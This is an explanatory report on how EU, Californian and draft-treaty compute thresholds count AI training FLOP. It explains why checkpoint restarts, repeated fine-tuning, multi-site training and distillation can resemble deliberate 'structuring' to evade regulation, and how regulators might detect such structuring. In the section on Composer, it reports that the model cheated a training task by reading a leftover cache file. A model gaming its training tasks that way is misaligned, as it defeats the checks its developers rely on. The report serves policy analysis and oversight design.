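# Legitimate engineering practices that resemble deliberate evasion of AI compute rules

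## How compute rules count training, and why split work draws suspicion

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training a modern AI model takes so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros. Laws in the European Union and California now use such totals to pick out the AI models that need closer oversight, and some proposed treaties would use them to forbid large-scale training. A rule's compute threshold is the amount above which it applies.

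To apply any compute threshold, a regulator must decide which operations to count together. Developers seldom train a large model in one continuous run at one site. For ordinary engineering reasons, they stop training and resume it later, train a finished model further, spread the work over several sites, and build new models from the parts or outputs of old ones. To an outsider reading machine logs, each practice can look like a large training run that was split to keep every piece under the threshold. Regulators will accuse honest developers if they treat every such case as evasion, but they can't enforce the threshold if they accept every case.

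### What the number measures

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. A small group of chips running for a year can perform as much compute as a large group running for a week.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to like this measure. More training compute generally means a more capable model, developers can estimate the figure before they start, and others can check it afterwards. High totals also cost millions of dollars, which keeps small companies and university groups out of scope. But compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time because algorithms improve. The article cites research estimating that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the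 compute budget about every nine months. It therefore recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Crossing a threshold is legal in the EU and California but brings duties, which developers can avoid by staying below it.

### Two formulas for the same total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed public account of how to count training compute. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the EU's AI Act on them. They offer two methods.

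One method works from the design of the model. For the large language models in common use, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The six comes from the work that each token causes. Running a token through the model costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards to see how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. A small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

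The other method works from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose the small model trained on 8 chips for 37,500 seconds, a little over ten hours, and each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and ran at 40% utilisation. Then C = 8 × 37,500 × 10^15 × 0.4, which is again 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

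A job is one continuous piece of work submitted to a computing cluster, and a training run is all the jobs that together carry out one planned stage of training. Under both formulas, a run in forty jobs has the same C as a run in one job, apart from any work the developer has to repeat after a stop. In the design formula, D is the total number of tokens across all jobs. If the number of chips changes during the run, the guidelines tell developers to apply the hardware formula to each period and add up the results.

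The harder part is deciding which compute to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, and the law-journal article found no agreed standard. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, which the European Commission interprets broadly. Its guidelines include fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discarded. If a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters), the compute that produced those weights also counts. The guidelines exclude safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results nobody used, operations that chips repeat only to save memory, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, the technique of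 training one model on the outputs of another.

These choices can change a total considerably, and the guidelines require a developer's figure to be accurate only to within 30%, in its own best judgement. An honest report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is thus compatible with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's main threshold. A total just below a threshold is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of what the developer was trying to do.

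### The thresholds in December 2026

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that they include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

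The EU threshold might not have lasted until then. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without new legislation, and France and Germany wanted it raised, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by the following April the Commission had still made no commitment, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, left the threshold at 10^25. The threshold is in Article 51, and the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56.

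The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, both in the document itself and on the European Commission's publication page. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two other dates, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, which would suggest a new version. But it describes the same 10^23 test, so a mistake in the year is much more likely.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the total includes both initial training and later fine-tuning or other modification. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure for federal reporting, but President Trump revoked the order.

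Proposed treaties set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. No government has adopted it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, for models that have already been pre-trained, any further training above 10^23 FLOP, including fine-tuning. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any set of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility and listed in a register that governments update every 90 days. The stakes for developers would be higher under this treaty because a run over the limit would be prohibited,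 not just subject to notification.

### Job, model, cluster, developer

A threshold also needs a unit, something over which to add the operations up.

Counting compute per job suits cloud companies, which see the jobs customers submit but may not know which model each job serves. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) starts from a per-job scheme in which cloud providers report large training jobs to a central body.

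Counting per model means adding up all the compute that went into one model, however many jobs it took. The AI Act and SB 53 both do this. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model, and all later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model. The policy proposal *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also counts per model, and its total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, the fine-tuning, and the compute used to prepare the fine-tuning data.

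Per-cluster rules, such as the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold, measure computing capacity regardless of how it has been used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, likewise separates thresholds on total FLOP from thresholds on processing speed.

Counting per developer would add up all of a company's training. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 does this, but SB 53 does consider the developer's size. It covers models based on their total training compute, while its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on what CalMatters' digest of the bill calls a "large frontier developer", a category that depends partly on gross revenue.

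The unit a limit applies to can matter more than the size of the limit. The table below compares three invented but ordinary projects against a hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP per job, per model and per developer, and against the treaty's limit of 16 H100s per cluster.

| Project | Per job | Per model | Per developer | Per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained in four successive jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP on 5,000 H100s | Under | Over (1.6 × 10^25) | Over (1.6 × 10^25) | Over |
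| Three unrelated models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each trained in one job on 5,000 H100s | Under | Under | Over (1.5 × 10^25) | Over |
| One small model of 10^21 FLOP, trained in one job on 64 H100s | Under | Under | Under | Over |

The result can also depend on who does the training, even when the computation is identical. If a model is trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its original provider fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, the EU total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. If an independent company does the same fine-tuning, a different test applies. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning here takes 22%, so the independent company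 would generally not become a provider.

The draft treaty's training limits apply to each "training run", which it defines as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This definition covers nearly every training technique, but it doesn't specify when two successive rounds of training on one model count as one run. A developer who fine-tunes a model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP in spring and the same amount in autumn exceeds the 10^23 limit only if the two rounds count as one run.

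On paper, splitting a training run into jobs doesn't change a developer's duties under the AI Act or SB 53, because those duties depend on the total compute. Split work draws suspicion because the machines' operators, who are best placed to watch, see jobs and clusters, while the law applies to models. Until someone adds up the jobs that belong to one model, an honest run split into forty jobs looks much the same as a dishonest one.

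### Structuring, and why purpose belongs in the definition

The term for the dishonest version, "structuring", comes from banking. Banks must report large cash transactions, and customers who break a large sum into smaller ones to avoid the report are "structuring" their transactions. Seferis and Fist apply the term to AI, defining compute structuring as when developers "split or modify compute workloads for the purpose of avoiding regulation".

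Under that definition, splitting a workload counts as structuring only if the people who planned it meant to evade the rules. A developer who divides a training run because half the chips are available only in March is not structuring. Without the purpose requirement, the definition would cover most large training projects.

Seferis and Fist describe three forms of structuring, two of which resemble legitimate practice. In the sequential form, a developer passes partly trained weights from one job to the next, perhaps under different cloud accounts, and keeps each job below the reporting threshold. Resuming an interrupted run works the same way technically. In the disaggregated form, several accounts or providers each train a copy of the model on part of the data and share updates from time to time, as in legitimate training across several sites. The third form, masking, disguises training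 as something else, such as a weather simulation, and it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for doing that.

They argue that cloud providers could detect structuring with information they mostly already hold: which hardware a customer booked and for how long, how much data moved over the network, and how much energy the machines drew. They also assume that providers do not collect the customer's code, data or training settings, out of respect for privacy. Such records may well show that two jobs belong together (how reliably is a separate question), but they contain very little about why the work was split.

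The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also makes purpose part of its rule on hardware. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement", or do so to bring a set of chips below the 16-chip threshold. A laboratory that sells half its chips to cover its debts may also end up below the threshold. An inspector can't tell the two cases apart by counting chips and will need other evidence of the reason.

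Better instruments would not remove the difficulty. Verdict hardware means secure chips, or devices attached to them, that report whether a developer followed a rule without revealing the work itself. Koopmanschap and Barten list both on-chip and off-chip mechanisms among the ways to verify what chips are doing. Such hardware is attractive because it protects trade secrets, but its pass-or-fail result depends only on what the chips did, so a power failure and a plan to evade the rule would produce the same result if they led to the same sequence of operations.

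Four common practices run into this problem, each in its own way and each against a particular unit of counting.

| Practice | What happens | Suspicion it raises | Count at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from checkpoints | A job stops, and a later job continues from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state | The developer cut one run into jobs small enough to escape a report | Per job |
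| Repeated fine-tuning | The developer trains an existing model further, often many times over | Large-scale training continues in instalments, with each one passed off as a minor update and counted from zero | Per model, or per training run |
| Multi-site training | Computers in several places train one model and exchange updates | The developer spread one run over several clusters or accounts so that none of them looks large | Per cluster, or per job |
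| Reuse and distillation | A new model starts from existing weights, or learns from another model's outputs | Much of the compute behind the new model sits in an older model's total | Per model |

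## Saving and restarting a training run

Resuming from checkpoints is the most common of the four practices, because nobody can train a large model without it. A checkpoint has to contain everything the next step of training depends on. The weights are enough to use a model, but continuing to train it also requires the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to adjust each parameter after every batch of data. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which it should move) and one of their squares. As *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains, this optimiser state makes up most of a checkpoint, and training can't restart successfully without it.

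The checkpoint also stores the number of steps completed, the position in the training data, and the state of the random-number generators, all of which take up little space. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB (about two trillion bytes) for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, four for the weight and eight for the two averages, which leaves almost nothing for the rest.

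### From failure to restart

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips must finish their share of a step and combine their results before the next step begins, so one broken chip stops all of them. The operators or their software must then find the fault, replace the machine, reconnect the chips, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps run since it was saved.

Detecting a fault, reconnecting the chips and loading the checkpoint all take time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that faults with a clear error message take about a minute to detect, but a job that silently hangs may produce no log entry for 30 to 60 minutes. Reconnecting takes longer as clusters grow. At Meta, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*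 (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Those times were with Meta's own improved software; *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 chips. Loading can take even longer. On a South Korean cluster with 504 Nvidia B200 chips, loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

If everything returns to its earlier state, the chips can repeat exactly the same calculations. Wan and colleagues write that after changing the code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes deliberately go back several steps and check that the model's losses (its prediction errors) match the old ones to the last bit.

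Saving a checkpoint doesn't end a job. On the South Korean cluster, chip activity dipped briefly every two hours and 13 minutes while the machines wrote to storage, then training continued. A restart may end the job, depending on the scheduling software. Salpekar and colleagues describe a "cold" method, which returns all the chips to Meta's internal cloud and requests them again, and a "warm" method, which swaps in a few chips held in reserve. The same kind of chip failure could therefore appear as two jobs in one company's logs and one job in another's.

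### Why large runs stop so often

Individual chips are fairly reliable. The best-known public record is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of pre-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one for every 51,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a single chip working alone would run for almost six years between interruptions. With 16,384 chips working in step, the average gap was 54 × 24 / 419, or about 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the interruptions.

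Newer clusters are larger, and operators have become better at recovering.

| Cluster | Average time between interruptions | Time spent on useful training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 chips, 2025 | 56 hours | Not measured | Lablup |
| 9,600 chips, three-month run | About 12 hours, including planned restarts | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| 16,384 chips, 2024 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
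| About 32,000 chips | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| About 100,000 chips | 18 minutes (estimate) | 44%, or 80% with a new recovery method | Salpekar and colleagues |

Meta reports interruptions per server rather than per chip (2.3 per 1,000 servers per day), so the 2.6-hour figure assumes eight chips per server. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Meta estimates an interruption every 18 minutes for a cluster that size, so interruptions seem to increase faster than the number of chips.

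A full restart at that scale takes about 10 minutes, which leaves only eight minutes of training in every 18. Meta therefore divided the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. The other groups keep running, and the repaired group copies the current state from one of them. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 groups, so a failure typically removes 5% to 10% of the chips temporarily, and training stalls for about three minutes.

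### How often to save

Frequent saving wastes time on saving, and infrequent saving wastes work when something breaks. Let d be the time for which each save holds up training, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction d/T of the running time. A failure destroys the work done since the last save, which on average is half an interval. (*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) points out that this average holds whatever the statistical distribution of the failures.) Losing T/2 once in every M costs a fraction T/(2M), so the total waste is

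W = d/T + T/(2M)

W is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−d/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, and so T = √(2dM)

This is the Young–Daly interval, which Young published in 1974 and Daly later refined. Restarting after a failure also takes time, but that time doesn't depend on T, so it drops out of the derivative. The formula works well when d is much shorter than T, and T much shorter than M.

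For Llama 3.1, M was 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. d can't be determined from Meta's paper, but if each save held up training for 60 seconds, T = √(2 × 60 × 11,100) ≈ 1,150 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Saving would then have taken about 5% of the running time and redoing lost work about another 5%, not counting time spent restarting. Meta reported over 90% useful time, so each save probably held up training for less than a minute.

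Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, make two practical corrections. The first is that slow restarts favour somewhat longer intervals between saves. With one failure an hour, 30-second saves and 16-minute restarts, the best interval rises from 7.7 to 9.2 minutes. The second is that some faults go unnoticed until after the next save, which may then be corrupt, so operators need to keep more than one old checkpoint, and a store full of them is normal.

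In practice, teams don't follow the formula closely. Lablup calculated an ideal interval of 45 minutes for the first and longest phase of training on its cluster, where each save took 18 seconds, but it saved every 133 minutes. It lost 2.2% of running time, only slightly more than the 1.3% or so it would have lost at the ideal interval. At the other extreme, ByteDance cut the delay per save to a few hundredths of a second and could save after every step. Because legitimate intervals vary this much, a regulator can't learn much from the interval alone.

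### Llama 3.1 405B under a per-job limit

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's main threshold. If each unexpected interruption ended a job, the failures during a 54-day part of the run cut that work into some 420 pieces. The hardware formula gives 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for those 54 days, or roughly 7 × 10^22 per piece, based on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, at 41% utilisation and 90% useful time.

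Seferis and Fist suggest that a single job should attract attention at 10^24 FLOP. The average segment of Llama 3.1's training run between restarts used less than a tenth of that. A rule based only on the compute of each job would therefore have missed the whole run, although Meta had done nothing to hide it. Flagging every resumed job instead would have produced more than 400 flags in eight weeks.

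Seferis and Fist propose a better method than either. It also uses a job's computing speed, which interruptions don't change, and adds up successive jobs from the same customer. The regulator can then compare the total across hundreds of restarts with the threshold.

### Breaks without a fault

Many interruptions are planned. Meta counted another 47 of these in the same 54 days, for firmware upgrades and changes to settings or data. Developers also stop to improve their code. Wan and colleagues show a job on 1,000 chips that was split into 28 runs over ten days by faults and changes. ByteDance saves its less urgent changes for the next failure, or applies them after a set period, such as 24 hours, if nothing fails. Because one restart can both fix a fault and introduce changes, new code after a crash isn't a sign that the crash was an excuse.

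On a shared cluster, a more important job can interrupt one already running. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes clusters where the lowest-priority jobs were guaranteed only two hours before they could be interrupted. Cloud companies also sell spare capacity at a discount but can take it back at short notice. A run on such machines is split into fragments whose length depends on demand from other customers.

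Some developers move a run to another cluster or provider because a lease has ended, newer chips have arrived or someone has offered a better price. This used to be awkward when checkpoints depended on a particular arrangement of chips. The format that Tao and colleagues describe records where each piece of data belongs in the whole model, so training can resume on a different arrangement. To an outside observer, such a move closely resembles sequential structuring. The lease or price quotation would be better evidence of the reason for the move than anything in the machine logs.

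Developers may also return to an earlier checkpoint because training has gone wrong. When the loss suddenly jumps, they can go back to a checkpoint from before the jump, skip the batches that seem to have caused it or change the settings, and continue. Faulty chips can do similar damage without any error message. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly took on enormous values, and engineers traced the fault to a single machine. Salpekar and colleagues report 37 interruptions from numerical problems, all from seven machines. After such a rollback, the data order may have an intentional gap where batches were skipped.

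### Should repeated steps count?

After a crash, the chips have to repeat some training steps. On the South Korean cluster, 23 abnormal stops destroyed 22.6 hours of work out of 1,294, or 1.7%. For Llama 3.1, assuming 19 minutes between saves, the loss would have been about 5%. Both losses are small compared with the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines, but they could determine whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it.

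The guidelines don't mention steps lost in a rollback, and their wording supports both counting and excluding them. As a general rule, providers should count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A step lost in a crash contributed nothing, since the final model learned only from the repeat. But providers should also include all compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and the lost step did update them until the rollback. The hardware formula counts both the lost step and its repeat unless the developer subtracts one. In the design formula, the answer depends on whether D means the tokens in the data or the tokens the chips processed.

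It makes more sense to count a step only once when a developer repeats it after a crash. Otherwise, two identical models could fall on different sides of a threshold because one developer had worse hardware. Deliberately repeating steps to check new code resembles the diagnostic work that the guidelines already exclude.

Stretches of training that a developer abandons after a loss spike are harder to classify. If all that survives is the knowledge that certain data caused trouble, the stretch seems to fall under the exclusion for compute that helps only through lessons learnt by people. But the developer may keep the abandoned checkpoint and later merge its weights into the final model. The guidelines count the compute behind merged weights, so the stretch would then have to go back into the total. Developers should therefore list discarded steps in their records and say what became of them.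 If they only subtracted the compute, nobody outside the company could explain why the reported figure differed from the figure from the machines.

### The other kind of checkpointing

Engineers also use the word "checkpointing" for a way of saving memory, called activation checkpointing or activation recomputation. When a model processes a batch, each layer produces intermediate results called activations, which the chips need again when they work backwards through the layers to calculate the corrections. Keeping all the activations takes a lot of memory, so the chips can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. This doesn't involve stopping or restarting the run, or saving a copy of the model.

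Recomputation runs every token through the model a second time, which adds two operations per parameter to the six in the design formula. The chips therefore perform about 8 × P × D operations, a third more than the formula gives. When Tao and colleagues recomputed every block of a model, peak memory use fell by about a quarter and training became about a fifth slower.

The guidelines exclude recomputed operations, so a truthful report can give a lower figure than an accurate hardware count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the design formula and recomputes all activations. A counter on the chips would show almost 1.07 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, but the correct figure under the guidelines is still 8 × 10^24. An inspector who compares the two needs to know whether the developer used recomputation. If the developer uses the hardware formula, U should cover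 only the operations that the guidelines count, as Meta's 41% for Llama 3.1 does.

### What the breaks look like

The timing and cause of the breaks are more informative than their number. Hardware fails at irregular moments. In the ten chip failures that Lablup examined, the jobs had been running for between 42 minutes and almost seven days. The chips' driver software recorded an error code each time, and in one case monitoring data showed activity on the faulty machine collapsing at the same moment while the machines around it kept running. Breaks in very large runs can also be detected from power use. When all the chips in Meta's Llama cluster stopped or started together, the data centre's power demand could change by tens of megawatts.

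Pauses and job counts are weaker clues to evasion, because long pauses and many tiny jobs are ordinary on a cluster with problems. On the South Korean cluster, automatic restarts typically came 10 or 11 minutes after a stop, while the gap before a manual restart ranged from nothing to more than seven hours. Many restarts failed. One task failed 30 times in a row, and only 13 of the 104 jobs that staff started by hand got as far as training.

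| Trace | Fits fault tolerance | Needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per job | Very uneven | Nearly equal, and just below a limit |
| Before the break | An error code, a maintenance notice or pre-emption | Healthy machines and no notice |
| Number of breaks | In line with the cluster's record | A few, with no failures among them |
| After the break | Same account, mostly the same machines | A new account or provider |

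Compute per job can be strong evidence, as the Llama figures show. That cluster needed about 42 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. If failures strike at random every 3.1 hours on average, the chance of running for 42 hours without one is e^(−42/3.1), or roughly one in 700,000. Failures would therefore be a very unlikely explanation for a series of jobs on that cluster that all ended just short of 10^24 FLOP. But the calculation assumes that a failure ends the job, which Meta's newer recovery method is designed to prevent. On clusters that use this method, honest runs may have few breaks, most of them planned.

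A matching training state is easier to misread. If a later job starts from the checkpoint an earlier job saved and continues with the next batch of data, the two almost certainly belong to one run. A proper recovery looks like this, but a developer who split the run on purpose would also want training to continue smoothly. Continuity is a reason to add the jobs' compute together, and it can help prove how a developer trained a model, but it doesn't explain why the run stopped. To find that out, an inspector would look at what happened just before the break, and a developer who changed accounts at the same moment would need to show why.

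## Training the same model again and again

A restart resumes a planned training run after an interruption. Developers also train finished models further, with new data or for a new purpose. Job logs can look much the same in both cases, because one job writes a checkpoint and a later one reads it.

### The stages of a current model

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Mid-training uses the same method on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as code or long documents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. To update a released model, the developer may repeat any stage after pre-training.

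Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that two companies took through these stages. Cursor, which makes a programming tool of the same name (since renamed Grok Build), started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor continued the pre-training on mostly code data. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase that extended them to 256,000. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

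Cursor also branched off from this sequence. It took a checkpoint from the middle of the continued pre-training and trained extra layers on top of it to help the finished model produce text faster. It then trained those layers together with the rest of the model in the last two phases. Two jobs that start from the same checkpoint may therefore be ordinary engineering.

It is hard to tell from the chips which stage of training they are running. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect on the model. Reinforcement learning looks different because much of the work is generating attempts. Cursor, for example, used separate groups of machines to generate attempts and to update the weights.

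### How much compute each stage takes

Developers publish very little about this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only developer of recent reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute. For older models, Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

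Composer is far from those figures. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page *Composer* puts the company's own training at 85% of the total. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* interprets the chart behind this figure as attributing 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

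| Model | Share from the base | Share from Cursor's training | Cursor's training as a multiple of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |

Both sets of figures come from Cursor, which had an interest in making its own share look large. Robinson gave the first set while users were pressing the company to explain why it hadn't named the base model. The figures combine continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much compute each took. Even if Cursor exaggerated considerably, the later stages took far more than the 1% that was typical a few years earlier. A rule that ignored everything after pre-training would leave out most of the compute used to train this model.

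### Why developers work in steps

One reason to keep training an existing model is cost. By starting from Kimi K2.5, Cursor avoided paying for a pre-training run. It has since begun to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cost also helps to explain the order of the phases, because long sequences take more compute to process and a model can learn most of what it needs from shorter ones.

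Working in steps also lets a team test an idea before committing all the compute it would need. Before relying on continued pre-training for Composer 2, Cursor tried it on a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with small, medium and large amounts of compute. It then gave all three versions the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower prediction errors after fine-tuning scored higher in reinforcement learning, which suggested that more compute for continued pre-training would lead to better results from reinforcement learning. In a cluster's logs, this experiment would appear as a group of similar jobs of increasing size.

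Cursor also needs new tasks for every further round of training, because it never trains on the same reinforcement-learning task twice. The tasks have to get harder too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the team selected and created more difficult ones as the run went on. The team used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

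Some further training repairs faults that nobody could have planned for. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the command-line tool. Cursor added new rewards to correct such behaviour. Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat. In one task, it was supposed to rebuild a deleted function, but it found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the answer from that.

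Updates can become so frequent that they are no longer separate events. Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with real users and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. Erben and colleagues name OpenAI's models as another family whose frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

### What the law adds together

Under the EU rule, an original provider's later development of a model counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release and however large the later training is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, confirms that the one-third test for modified models applies only to other companies. If an original provider used five times the pre-training compute on updates, that compute would still be added to the same model's running total, even if the provider gave the result a new name.

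The AI Act is less clear about updates after release. Its recital 111 (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law) defines cumulative compute in terms of activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after release falls outside that definition. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle and to notify it if the total reaches the threshold later. The Commission evidently disagrees with the provider's argument, then, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

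A smaller question is whether the compute a model uses to attempt its training tasks during reinforcement learning counts toward the total. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score the attempts, but they don't mention the attempts themselves. These closely resemble private synthetic data, which the guidelines do count. For a model such as Composer, including the attempts could change the total a great deal.

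California's SB 53, in defining a frontier model, also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The definition sets no minimum size for a round of fine-tuning. It also doesn't require the developer to have done the original training run, so a company that builds on someone else's model may have to count the compute used to train that model.

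An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a different approach. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, fine-tuning would have created a new covered model only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning used at least another 3 × 10^25. A model that began below 10^26 and passed it through fine-tuning would apparently not have been covered.

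### One base and three updates

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and later updates it three times, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Each step runs as a single job.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Limit of 10^25 per job | Cumulative limit of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| First update | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
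| Second update | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| Third update | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Under | Over |

The cumulative rule triggers at the third update, but the per-job rule wouldn't trigger even after a hundred such updates. A lower per-job limit would catch more, since all four jobs exceed the 10^24 FLOP that Seferis and Fist suggest, but somebody would still have to add up their compute.

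The deadline for notifying the Commission depends on how much compute the developer expected to use. The guidelines tell providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the developer intended all three updates from the start, its estimate should have been 1.05 × 10^25, and the two weeks for notification began when it made that estimate. If it planned only the base model and decided on each update later, the duty arose when it became clear that the third update would take the total over the threshold. The final model and total compute are the same in both cases, but only a developer that hadn't planned the updates can stay silent during pre-training in good faith.

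The final total is 5% over the threshold, well within the 30% margin of error, so a missing notification would be poor evidence of bad intent.

### The same updates by three companies

Now suppose that Company A trains the base model, and Companies B, C and D each make one update, starting from the previous company's version. The computation is the same as before, but Section 3.2 of the guidelines, on "downstream modifiers", leads to a different result.

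The section covers only companies that are distinct from the original provider and aren't acting on its behalf. If A hired the other three, their work counts as A's own, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, and A must notify the Commission. The Commission might also treat A as the company that modified the model if B fine-tunes it through an online service while A keeps the weights.

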